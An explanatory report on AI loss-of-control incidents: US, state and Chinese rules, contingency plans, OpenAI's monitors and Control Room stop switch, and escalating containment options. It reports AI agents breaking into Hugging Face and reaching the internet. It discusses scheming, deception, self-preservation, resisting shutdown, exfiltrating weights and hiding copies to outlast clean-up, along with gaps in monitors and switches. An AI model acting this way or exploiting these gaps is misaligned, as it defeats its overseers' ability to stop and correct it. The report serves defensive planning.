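California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model evading control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

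The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. The law doesn't specify where a threshold should be or what should happen when a model crosses it. An analysis written for the California State Assembly said an earlier draft of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* adds that the law doesn't require a kill switch or set a fixed testing regime.

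SB 53 therefore requires developers to describe a plan and follow it. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, whereas under a voluntary policy the same lapse would only embarrass the company. For the smallest company in the top category, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Developers also have an incentive to make modest promises, since a vague framework is hard to break. They may relax their frameworks too, provided they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

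Before or when releasing a model, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as release, and neither does internal use. For internal use, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The state thus learns something about models that the public has never heard of, though possibly only after months of heavy use.

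A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law also forbids developers to punish employees responsible for managing safety risks for telling the authorities about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This gives some legal protection to the internal dissent that company policies depend on.

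### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. But according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the ban would have applied only if the developer itself found the risk unreasonable.

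Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed to rewrite it, and she signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The text from the New York State Senate removes the ban, replacing the original article with sections on transparency, reporting and disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amended act largely matches California's law, including its use of a revenue test for large developers instead of one based on computing power.

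New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when the developer has determined that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), so a slow internal investigation could push the deadline back. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports a 24-hour limit for imminent danger. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50's summary of the bill. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

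Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large developers must publish a framework, issue a transparency report before each deployment, and regularly send the state emergency agency summaries of the risks of internal use. They must report incidents to that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. According to Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, the law has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger and the same fines as New York's.

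Illinois also requires outside audits, which neither of the other states does. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report. How much this adds depends on what the auditor checks, which two sources describe differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes an examination of the models' risks and the measures against them, while Carahsoft describes a check on whether the developer has complied with its own framework. An auditor who checked only compliance would have to pass a developer that followed a weak framework.

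### A voluntary federal review and a forced withdrawal

The US has no comparable federal statute. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It directs agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners".

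This review would come before even a limited release. However, the government may have at most 30 days, with no minimum, and the classified test covers only cyber ability, so a model that was dangerous only in biology wouldn't qualify. A clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* also rules out reading the order as permission for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The order doesn't require developers to have any safeguards, or even a plan. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) still advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules, and suggests that the framework could become a foundation for firmer oversight.

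On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to direct Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign. The government later let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed an export licence for either model, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was back online worldwide by 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic's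 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

The episode showed that a government can get a hosted model off the market within a day. The legal basis was awkward, because export controls regulate who receives a product, while officials acted because they doubted the model's safeguards. Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, objects that the government had to improvise with a trade measure that had no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His criticism of the measure seems right, but whether the withdrawal was justified depends on how weak the safeguards were.

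### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill would give the government a dedicated power over AI systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power, offered by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Each company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. It would have to consider both the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure and gentler steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version.

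Once the department found that a "covered incident" had occurred, it could order the company to act. Covered incidents include a model resisting a lawful shutdown or hiding its actions from a monitor, even if nobody has been hurt, and unintended behaviour that kills ten people or does $100 million in damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The bill would also require an incident report within 15 days.

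Unlike SB 53 and the two laws modelled on it, the bill would require a specific working safeguard regardless of what the company's own plan contained. It covers only companies that offer the system to others through a hosted service or similar means, so a model used only inside its developer might not be covered. A shutdown order also could not reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The bill had not passed by 6 August, when Lieu was pressing for it to pass before the end of the year, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

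### China

Since August 2023, China has required providers of generative AI services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people to register their models with regulators and pass a security assessment before release, as Zhang and colleagues explain. The government, not the developer, sets the standard. But the assessment mostly covers content and conduct, so a model that can help build a weapon could still pass. A provider must show, among other things, that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. A recommended technical standard from April 2025 lists 31 categories of risk, which are also mostly about content and conduct.

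China's arrangements for what happens afterwards borrow from its general system for disasters. The Emergency Response Law divides the handling of an earthquake, industrial accident or epidemic into four phases, and in September 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, applied them to generative AI:

1. In prevention and preparedness, providers invest in protections and response plans.
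2. In monitoring and early warning, they watch the model's inputs and outputs continuously, preferably with automated tools.
3. In response and rescue, they act quickly to contain the emergency.
4. In recovery and reconstruction, they review how well they responded.

China's emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Severity depends partly on the importance of the services and data affected and on the business losses, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). The guidelines are not law, although China's latest five-year plan also calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, according to aisafetychina's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*.

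Chinese central regulators have already acted quickly on a smaller problem, data security. In early 2026, after companies and local governments rushed to adopt an AI agent called OpenClaw, the regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. Zhang and colleagues think the first two phases need strengthening against catastrophe, and propose that China require tests for catastrophic risks and safety policies built on capability thresholds, like those of Western companies.

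### One incident under several laws

Imagine that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a large American developer learns that its model has escaped its control and broken into the control system of a European power grid. The intrusion has wrecked equipment beyond repair, and a hospital patient has died in the blackout. Other patients are still in danger. The developer has signed the EU Code, and assume that all three states' laws apply. If it recognises at once what has happened, it faces these deadlines:

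| Latest time for the first report | Who receives it | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | A suitable police or public safety authority, under the state laws | Discovery of an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Wednesday 3 March | EU AI Office | Awareness that the model was involved |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Illinois' emergency agency and attorney general | Learning of the incident |
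| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York's authorities | Deciding that a critical safety incident has occurred |
| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | Discovery of the incident |

If the Kill Switch Act were law, a report to Homeland Security would also be due on 16 March. If the developer's lawyers took until 8 March to decide that the event met New York's definition, New York's deadline would move to 11 March, but the European deadline would not change. If the developer filed its first European report on 3 March, an update would be due by 31 March unless it had resolved the incident.

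Now suppose the model broke in but nobody was hurt, and engineers restored the power within an hour. In Europe this could still be a serious cybersecurity breach, with a report due by 6 March. In California, the developer might not have to report it. A theft of the model's parameters or a loss of control counts there only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which has high thresholds. No harm is required if the model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The gap was deliberate. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments in September 2025 narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. As a result, California could fail to learn of near misses, which would give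 it the earliest warning.

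## How contingency plans for AI incidents are structured

The state laws allow developers up to 24 hours to report even the most urgent incidents to the authorities. A contingency plan sets out what people do during those hours, when they may not yet know whether anything is wrong, and in the weeks that follow.

Planners have borrowed most of the structure of AI incident plans from cybersecurity. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) points to the standard cycle from NIST, the US standards agency: preparation, detection, containment, recovery and a review afterwards. For AI, it helps to treat grading the incident, deciding whether to stop the system, and telling outsiders as separate steps, because people are likely to disagree about each of them.

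Each phase needs an owner, a trigger, a tool and a default action for when the owner does nothing. The default is easy to forget, and it matters most at three in the morning. For a developer running AI agents in its own data centre, a complete set of answers might look like this:

| Phase | Owner | Trigger | Tool | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Head of safety | A new model, or new access for an old one | List of every running job and its permissions | New access stays off |
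| Detection | Monitoring team | Activity on a list of warning signs | Automated monitors | Alert passes to the next person on call |
| Grading | Safety lead on call | An alert | Written severity scale | Use the higher grade |
| Decision | One named person, with a deputy | Time runs out before anyone rules out a real breach | Written authority to stop any job | Pause |
| Containment | Infrastructure team | The decision, or an automatic rule | Stop switch and network cut-off | Output stops if the switch fails |
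| Recovery | Someone outside the team whose work stopped | Evidence that the threat has gone | Restricted restart mode | Stay stopped |
| Investigation | People who did not run the system | Any incident above a set grade | Tamper-proof logs | Keep all records |
| Disclosure | Safety and legal leads | A legal deadline or an employee's request | Contact list and draft report | Disclose |

### Preparation

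How bad an incident gets depends heavily on what the AI system could access when the incident began. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends working on three things organisations can change today: the system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is where the system works and for what purpose. An affordance is something the system is able to do, such as send email. A permission is something it may do without asking, such as email colleagues but nobody else.

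A water company that wants an agent to plan pump maintenance, for example, would first note that water supply is critical infrastructure and work out what else would fail if the agent did. It would then ask whether the agent needs control of the pumps. If the agent only needs to read sensor data, the company can plan for bad advice rather than flooding at a treatment works. Apollo Research also warns that future systems might manipulate poorly informed staff into giving them more access, which is a good reason to decide beforehand who may grant it.

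Apollo Research concentrates on access because it thinks the science of measuring what models can do, and are inclined to do, is too immature to base governance on. But it expects this protection to erode as commercial and strategic pressure pushes AI into more important jobs with fewer restrictions. Society would then probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a single malfunction could set off a disaster. Avoiding disaster from then on would require every relevant system to work for its whole life without such a malfunction, which nobody could prove in advance.

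If that argument is right, contingency plans will be needed even if alignment research succeeds, since a well-aligned system can still malfunction. Airlines can fly without proof that an aircraft will never crash because society survives plane crashes, but Apollo Research is discussing systems whose failure could be a national catastrophe or worse.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that governments and other organisations had no common framework for analysing such incidents or responding to them. They recommend a shared definition of loss of control, with criteria for detecting it, and want developers to write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly. Without a shared definition, a company's engineers and its government contacts might have to argue about what "loss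 of control" means during an incident.

### Detection

According to Somani and colleagues, detection relies on tests before deployment and on monitoring by the developer, and outsiders check little of either. Models may behave differently in tests than in use. There is no consensus on which warning signs are best.

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of major threats. They list seven "indicators", or kinds of behaviour to look out for: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation and drift. Goal misgeneralisation means competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation. Drift means that a system's alignment gradually gets worse during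 use. The paper reports documented cases, which it calls "indications", of all seven.

An emergency plan needs triggers based on an AI system's actions, even if the underlying worry is about its motives, because actions are much easier to verify. An attempt to obtain extra permissions leaves a record that a program can check within seconds. Scheming, which one think tank defines as covertly pursuing other goals while appearing aligned, may leave no obvious record, and people could argue for weeks about whether it happened.

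OpenAI's monitors mostly look for actions: unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response, from probes of the model's internal activity to an automated investigation. OpenAI tests the system on recordings of past incidents and on simulated attacks, has testers try to get past it, and audits current traffic.

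Monitoring coverage matters as much as accuracy, because monitors can't flag problems in jobs they don't cover. Before its August changes, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and large RL runs, and left out some other work in which models used tools. By November, its monitors covered most internal and external use, including all internal use involving tools, according to EconoTimes.

### Grading the severity

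Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Later frameworks offer severity scales, but they were not all built for the same purpose.

The Institute for Security and Technology's scale describes the state of the whole field. At Level 0 there are no indications, and at Level 1 they appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 means there are isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 means there is a consistent pattern across different deployments. Level 4 adds widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control mechanisms have broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

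A government could use this scale to decide how worried to be. It would be less useful to an engineer responding to an alert, partly because the lower levels depend on where the behaviour appeared. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were taking part in a test, which suggests Level 1, but the harm to a real company suggests a higher level.

Apollo Research grades incidents by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. It reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 scenarios and sorted them into three degrees of loss of control. A "Deviation" causes damage below the economic threshold American agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but still possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. These degrees would help a legislator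 set different duties for different dangers, but to use them during an incident, an on-call team would have to guess the final damage within minutes.

Gruetzemacher grades an incident by the response it calls for, which is closer to what that team needs to know. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre. Class 1 measures seriously restrict infrastructure, for example by shutting down groups of data centres or cutting network links. Class 2 measures are emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure such as the power supply. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries between classes are vague. The framework is also limited to cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, but a developer may be able to end a Class 0 incident easily.

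Gruetzemacher also proposes a rule for moving up a class: the threshold for a measure should roughly match the damage the measure itself would do. Suppose cutting a region's data links would cost $5 billion, and a rogue system has so far done $200 million of damage. If officials wait for the damage to reach $5 billion, it may be too late to contain the system. The rule makes more sense when applied to expected damage. If there is a 10% chance that the system will go on to do $100 billion of damage, the expected loss is $10 billion, which justifies cutting the links.

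### The decision to stop

Somebody then has to choose between stopping work that may be harmless and letting it run while they find out. OpenAI has made this choice in advance for its highest-priority alerts. Under its 30-minute rule, staff should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show that the alarm is false, so even an engineer who is 80% sure that nothing is wrong should pause it.

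Under the rule, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams together, and "those teams" are expected to act. Each team may assume that another is dealing with it, and the research team has a reason to want the run to continue. Making one named person responsible, with a deputy, would be safer.

A contingency plan can automate some decisions. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's system now automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work if a research model reaches the internet. An automatic rule suits an event like this because it is fairly easy to recognise and should never happen during research. Such a rule would work poorly for an ambiguous sentence in a model's written reasoning.

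American politicians disagree about who should have the power to order larger measures, such as a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order one. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to the companies (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*), but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works. A company can act within minutes and understands its own systems, but it loses money by stopping. A government doesn't have that conflict, but it would learn of the problem later and would depend on the company's account of it. A plan could reasonably use both, with the company responsible for the first hour and the government for anything beyond the company's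 own buildings.

Gruetzemacher would require higher authority for each step up. Only the highest political level could order a Class 2 shutdown, and only after officials had verified the threat with great confidence. Such confidence may be impossible to get quickly, so Gruetzemacher suggests that protocols may need to default to a Class 2 shutdown if nobody can reach the people in charge of the infrastructure. This default is risky because an ordinary cyberattack on the telephone network could trigger it.

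### Containment

The best-documented stop switch is in *Control Room*, which OpenAI published on 9 November 2026. Control Room tracks all the research jobs that use a model, including training, evaluation and data processing. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses the request.

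宋淑美 (2026) explains in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* that the delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the permission check, which lets a cancelled job briefly keep using a stored permission, and that OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. If Control Room breaks, or someone disables or tampers with it, all the requests it governs fail until it works again. The system covers every frontier research job, and OpenAI is extending it to other research. Public services run on a more centralised design and have their own shutdown arrangements.

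Refusing by default means an attacker gains nothing by disabling the switch. It also means a routine fault would stop all of OpenAI's frontier research, so its engineers will be tempted to build a bypass. If one exists, the plan should specify who may use it.

Control Room resembles what Gruetzemacher calls a circuit breaker, an automatic interruption that people can quickly reset. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, such as when many AI agents compete for electricity or money faster than anyone can follow. Breaking the connection ends the problem because no agent is trying to prolong it. Circuit breakers also face relatively little political resistance because they resemble safety devices that people already accept.

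A system deliberately resisting control will adapt to each countermeasure. For this case, Gruetzemacher proposes a series of escalating measures that people authorise one at a time and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The first measures are to monitor the affected system more closely, isolate it and possibly use other AI against it. The next are to deny it computing power and split up networks, with other countries' help, and the last is to shut down power and production. The measures target what Gruetzemacher says an AI system needs to operate at scale, namely data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity.

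This distinction shows the limits of Control Room. OpenAI needs it for models with advanced hacking ability, which could be adversarial, but the permission check works only while the model runs on OpenAI's own computers. A copy running elsewhere would not be subject to it. According to Somani and colleagues, conventional defences such as firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Even a company's ordinary commercial models can be hard to switch off. Experts cited by Stan note that large models run across data centres around the world, with no single point of failure by design, and that the company may not control all of these centres.

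### Last-resort options

According to Gruetzemacher's summary, a 2025 RAND analysis by Vermeer considers three technical options for governments facing a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. The options are to use specialised AI against it, shut down the internet, or set off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would disable electronics over a wide area.

The specialised AI could be a "hunter/killer" that finds and destroys the rogue system, or "digital vermin" that multiply quickly and compete with it for computing resources. Vermeer isn't sure the vermin could compete effectively. Gruetzemacher thinks the hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target, in which case whoever released it might have two systems to control. Both tools are hypothetical, and Gruetzemacher would save them for clearing up after containment, since neither can immediately cut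 a rogue system off from electricity or networks.

Vermeer thinks a complete global internet shutdown would be particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher replies that a partial shutdown could still disrupt the AI system, though the system would probably keep spreading. An electromagnetic pulse would work by destroying things that people also need. Gruetzemacher groups it with Class 2 measures, which would probably harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water. These measures make sense only if humanity is about to completely lose control of its future.

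Relying on any of these options would be a mistake. They are the best argument for putting effort into the first hour of an incident, when stopping a model may mean losing no more than some research.

### The response-time budget

A plan helps only if people can carry it out before the harm becomes irreversible. Counting from the moment the dangerous activity begins, that means:

*time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to irreversible harm*

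OpenAI has published a figure for part of each term on the left:

| Step | OpenAI's figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| From the monitors surfacing the activity to an alert | 30 minutes | The time before the monitors pick anything up |
| From the alert to a decision | 30 minutes | Delays if staff don't respond or don't follow the rule |
| From the decision to the end of output | 35 seconds | Anything the model has already set in motion |
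| Total | 60 minutes 35 seconds | |

The total is neither a worst case nor a typical one. The first figure is a target, and OpenAI's automated layers may often act faster. The automatic pause for internet access removes the second step. But the total counts time only from when the monitoring system flags the activity, so it excludes the most dangerous possibility, that the monitors miss a model's activity for days. The figures also come from different months and may never have described a single procedure. An incident can also continue after the model's output stops, because a program that the agent has already launched elsewhere will keep running.

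The case of the agent that got online on 20 September shows that a fast alert does not guarantee a fast response. Stan reports that the alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query to an outside chatbot, well within the target. But the automatic stop failed and staff had to end the run by hand, so the whole response took about two hours and 40 minutes. OpenAI announced Control Room seven weeks later.

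Whether a one-hour response is fast enough depends on the harm. Suppose a model tries to send out a copy of its own parameters, which take up one terabyte. At one gigabit a second, this would take about two hours and 13 minutes, so a response within an hour would stop the transfer before it was half done. At ten gigabits a second, the transfer would finish in about 13 minutes. A developer could therefore make a one-hour response fast enough by limiting how quickly data can leave the building.

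Running many agents also reduces the time available to respond. If 10,000 agents each take an action every ten seconds, they take about 35,000 actions in 35 seconds and 3.6 million in an hour. Some harms happen too fast for any alert to help. For example, an agent can delete a database or send a damaging message in about a second. The only effective controls for these harms are set up in the preparation phase, by denying the agent permission or requiring a person to approve the action first.

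### Recovery

Containment stops the damage from growing, but the AI system may still be present. Gruetzemacher therefore adds a step, threat neutralisation, between containment and recovery. If people restore the network or the power before neutralising the threat, the incident may start again.

After an accident, neutralising the agents may only require turning off the mechanism that let them coordinate. An adversarial system, however, could prepare for the clean-up. Gruetzemacher imagines one that has hidden parts of itself on consumer devices and waits for signs that the emergency is over. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would be the surest remedy, but it would be enormously expensive. A more practical measure is to restart machines in a "safe mode", with limited functions, while engineers check them.

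A simpler response to an incident inside one company is to abandon the model. OpenAI, for example, decided not to resume training the model involved in the September incident. This discards expensive work, so the plan should specify who can order it, and that person should not be the one whose project would be set back.

Recovery from a Class 1 or Class 2 response would also have to repair the harm the response caused. Supply chains depend on digital networks, and an interruption lasting days could stop deliveries of food and medicine. Gruetzemacher argues that a recovery should be judged on more than speed, because one that restored services quickly but concentrated power in a few hands could leave society less able to change course next time.

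### Investigation and disclosure

Investigators need logs that the AI system could not have altered, and the freedom to find their own employer at fault. OpenAI can provide such logs itself. For investigators with that freedom, it could turn to the assessors from four outside organisations that it has begun to embed in the company. The protocols OpenAI has published for their work would also suit an incident investigation. They cover secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, and responsible disclosure periods, which give a company time to fix a weakness before it becomes public.

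An assessor who already has a desk and access to the systems could start on the day of an incident, while a newcomer might spend weeks negotiating terms. But an assessor who had approved a monitor would be in an awkward position investigating why it failed. With four organisations involved, OpenAI could give that investigation to one that had not examined the monitor. It would also help to settle beforehand who can call in the investigators, which records they may see, and whether they can publish over the company's objections, because a company that decides these terms after an incident can limit the investigation's independence.

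OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, describes how the company will track, investigate and publish cases of misalignment. OpenAI released it with six reports on worrying or unexpected behaviour from the previous six months. According to EconoTimes, any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group. That group is internal, so an employee who thinks the company is hiding something has to persuade other insiders.

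Somani and colleagues recommend that governments set up disclosure channels and protections for whistleblowers at AI companies, and consider making some incident reports mandatory. The state laws and the EU Code have since partly met these recommendations. Voluntary disclosure is still useful for near misses, which often fall outside the legal definitions.

### Open-weight models

Most of this structure depends on the developer still running the model, so little of it applies to open-weight models. Somani and colleagues point out that others can use and modify these models with little oversight, so detecting an incident would depend on someone noticing the damage.

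Containment is still possible in principle, because Gruetzemacher's measures target infrastructure rather than a particular company's model. A cloud provider can close an account whatever model the customer is running. But one scenario in the framework is a swarm of fairly unsophisticated agents that copy themselves across cloud services and home devices, and are hard to eradicate even though no single agent is very dangerous. Gruetzemacher also expects a sharp jump between incidents involving one data centre and those involving many. An incident involving a dangerous open-weight model could bypass the less disruptive Class 0 measures entirely, leaving officials to choose between disrupting networks and tolerating the harm.

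The developer owns the contingency plan for a hosted model. For an open-weight model, some combination of cloud providers, network operators and government agencies would have to own it, and they need to agree on triggers and contacts before the release. Recovery from an incident involving an open-weight model also has no clear end, since anyone who kept the file can start the model again.

### When control cannot be regained

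Gruetzemacher's framework begins with the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, under which regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". Extremely costly cases need a plan for containment, neutralisation and recovery. Planning a response to impossible cases is pointless because no response would succeed. Such cases do not necessarily mean extinction, since people might survive indefinitely in a world they no longer controlled. That outcome seems to fall between Apollo Research's Bounded and Strict degrees.

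Planners can make such cases rarer. Gruetzemacher suggests that experts list the situations in which people could never regain control, and then change physical systems and institutions so that people could regain it, though with heavy losses. For example, robots could require regular cryptographic authorisation from infrastructure that people control, enforced in the hardware so that no software could override it. Power stations could keep a physical shutdown that nobody can bypass over a network, and restarting them could require two people on site. This approach draws on other RAND work and relies on physical and mathematical limits that even a much more intelligent system could not get round.

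A second kind of preparation makes containment easier to survive. Officials will hesitate to cut the power if hospitals would fail within a day, so reserves of food, medicine and backup electricity make the threat of a shutdown more credible. Gruetzemacher adds that a credible threat could deter an AI system from trying to take over. But deterrence only works on a system with something to lose, and Gruetzemacher also expects that a system about to be replaced might take large risks.

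The programme is more politically realistic than a halt to AI development, but it is still very large. Nobody can know that a list of fatal situations is complete, it isn't clear which organisation could manage the work, and protections in one country may do little if others lack them. The work also must be done before an emergency, because a hostile system that already controls a fleet of robots will not install an update that makes them ask people for permission.

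## Arguments about when safeguards must be ready

Some protections are useless unless they are in place before they are needed. This problem is common, and a fleet of robots under hostile control is an extreme example. People who agree on this still disagree about how early the protections must be ready and whether one company should stop and wait for them when its rivals won't.

### Harm that nobody can undo

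The simplest argument for acting before release has three premises:

1. An AI system could cause harms that nobody can reverse, such as deaths or the theft of its own parameters.
2. Adding a safeguard afterwards does not repair those harms.
3. Nobody can tell beforehand which use of the system will cause them.

Therefore, safeguards against those harms must work before the first use that could cause them.

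For some harms, safeguards must be ready before a model is first used. Anthropic's 2023 policy distinguished the risks of using a model from the risks of merely possessing one, since a thief could steal it or it could escape. The policy required safeguards against the risks of possession before further training. If a model turned out to have passed the next danger level during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to its parameters, and executives would consider deleting them. Deletion would prevent later theft but would not remove a copy that had already been stolen or had escaped.

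In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a group of agents as misaligned as those that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is only a forecast, but it shows why a mild incident is weak evidence that the next will be mild.

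The best reply is that waiting also does irreversible harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a powerful model would speed up medical research, some people will die because of the delay.

This reply limits the argument but doesn't refute it. It is a reason not to hold back a whole model because of one dangerous ability when the developer could release the rest. It is also a reason not to require every safeguard to be perfect, since the developer of a hosted chatbot that gives bad tax advice can correct it the following week. It is a much weaker reason to release a model without safeguards against a harm that could kill millions, because a late release still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards.

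### Counting back from the danger

Because safeguards have a lead time, a developer that starts when the danger appears will finish too late. The latest it can safely start is:

*latest start = arrival of the ability − time to build and test the safeguard − margin for delays*

The arrival date is a forecast, however, and planning around its average is a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard takes 12 months to build and the developer wants a three-month margin. The developer thinks the ability has a 25% chance of arriving in month 12, a 25% chance in month 24 and a 50% chance in month 36. The average is month 27, and subtracting 15 months gives a start in month 12, when there is already a 25% chance that the ability will arrive.

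| Ability arrives (invented) | Chance | Start in month 12, ready in month 24 | Start now, ready in month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 25% | 12 months late | Just in time |
| Month 24 | 25% | Just in time | 12 months early |
| Month 36 | 50% | 12 months early | 24 months early |

If the developer plans for the average arrival date, there is a one-in-four chance that the safeguard will be a year late, which is an expected delay of three months. If each month without the safeguard costs $50 million, whether in expected harm or in holding the model back, the expected loss is $150 million. If starting a year early costs an extra $30 million, the developer should start now, even though the ability probably won't arrive for at least two years. More generally, when being late costs much more than being early, the developer should plan for a date early enough that the ability is unlikely to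 arrive before it.

Safeguards developed early may turn out to be the wrong ones. Anthropic compared its 2023 policy to "building the airplane while flying it" and left the higher safety levels for later. But some work is useful whatever the next model is like, so a developer can start early on keeping tamper-proof logs, limiting how fast data can leave and hiring people who can test safeguards. It can wait to build filters for particular threats until it understands those threats.

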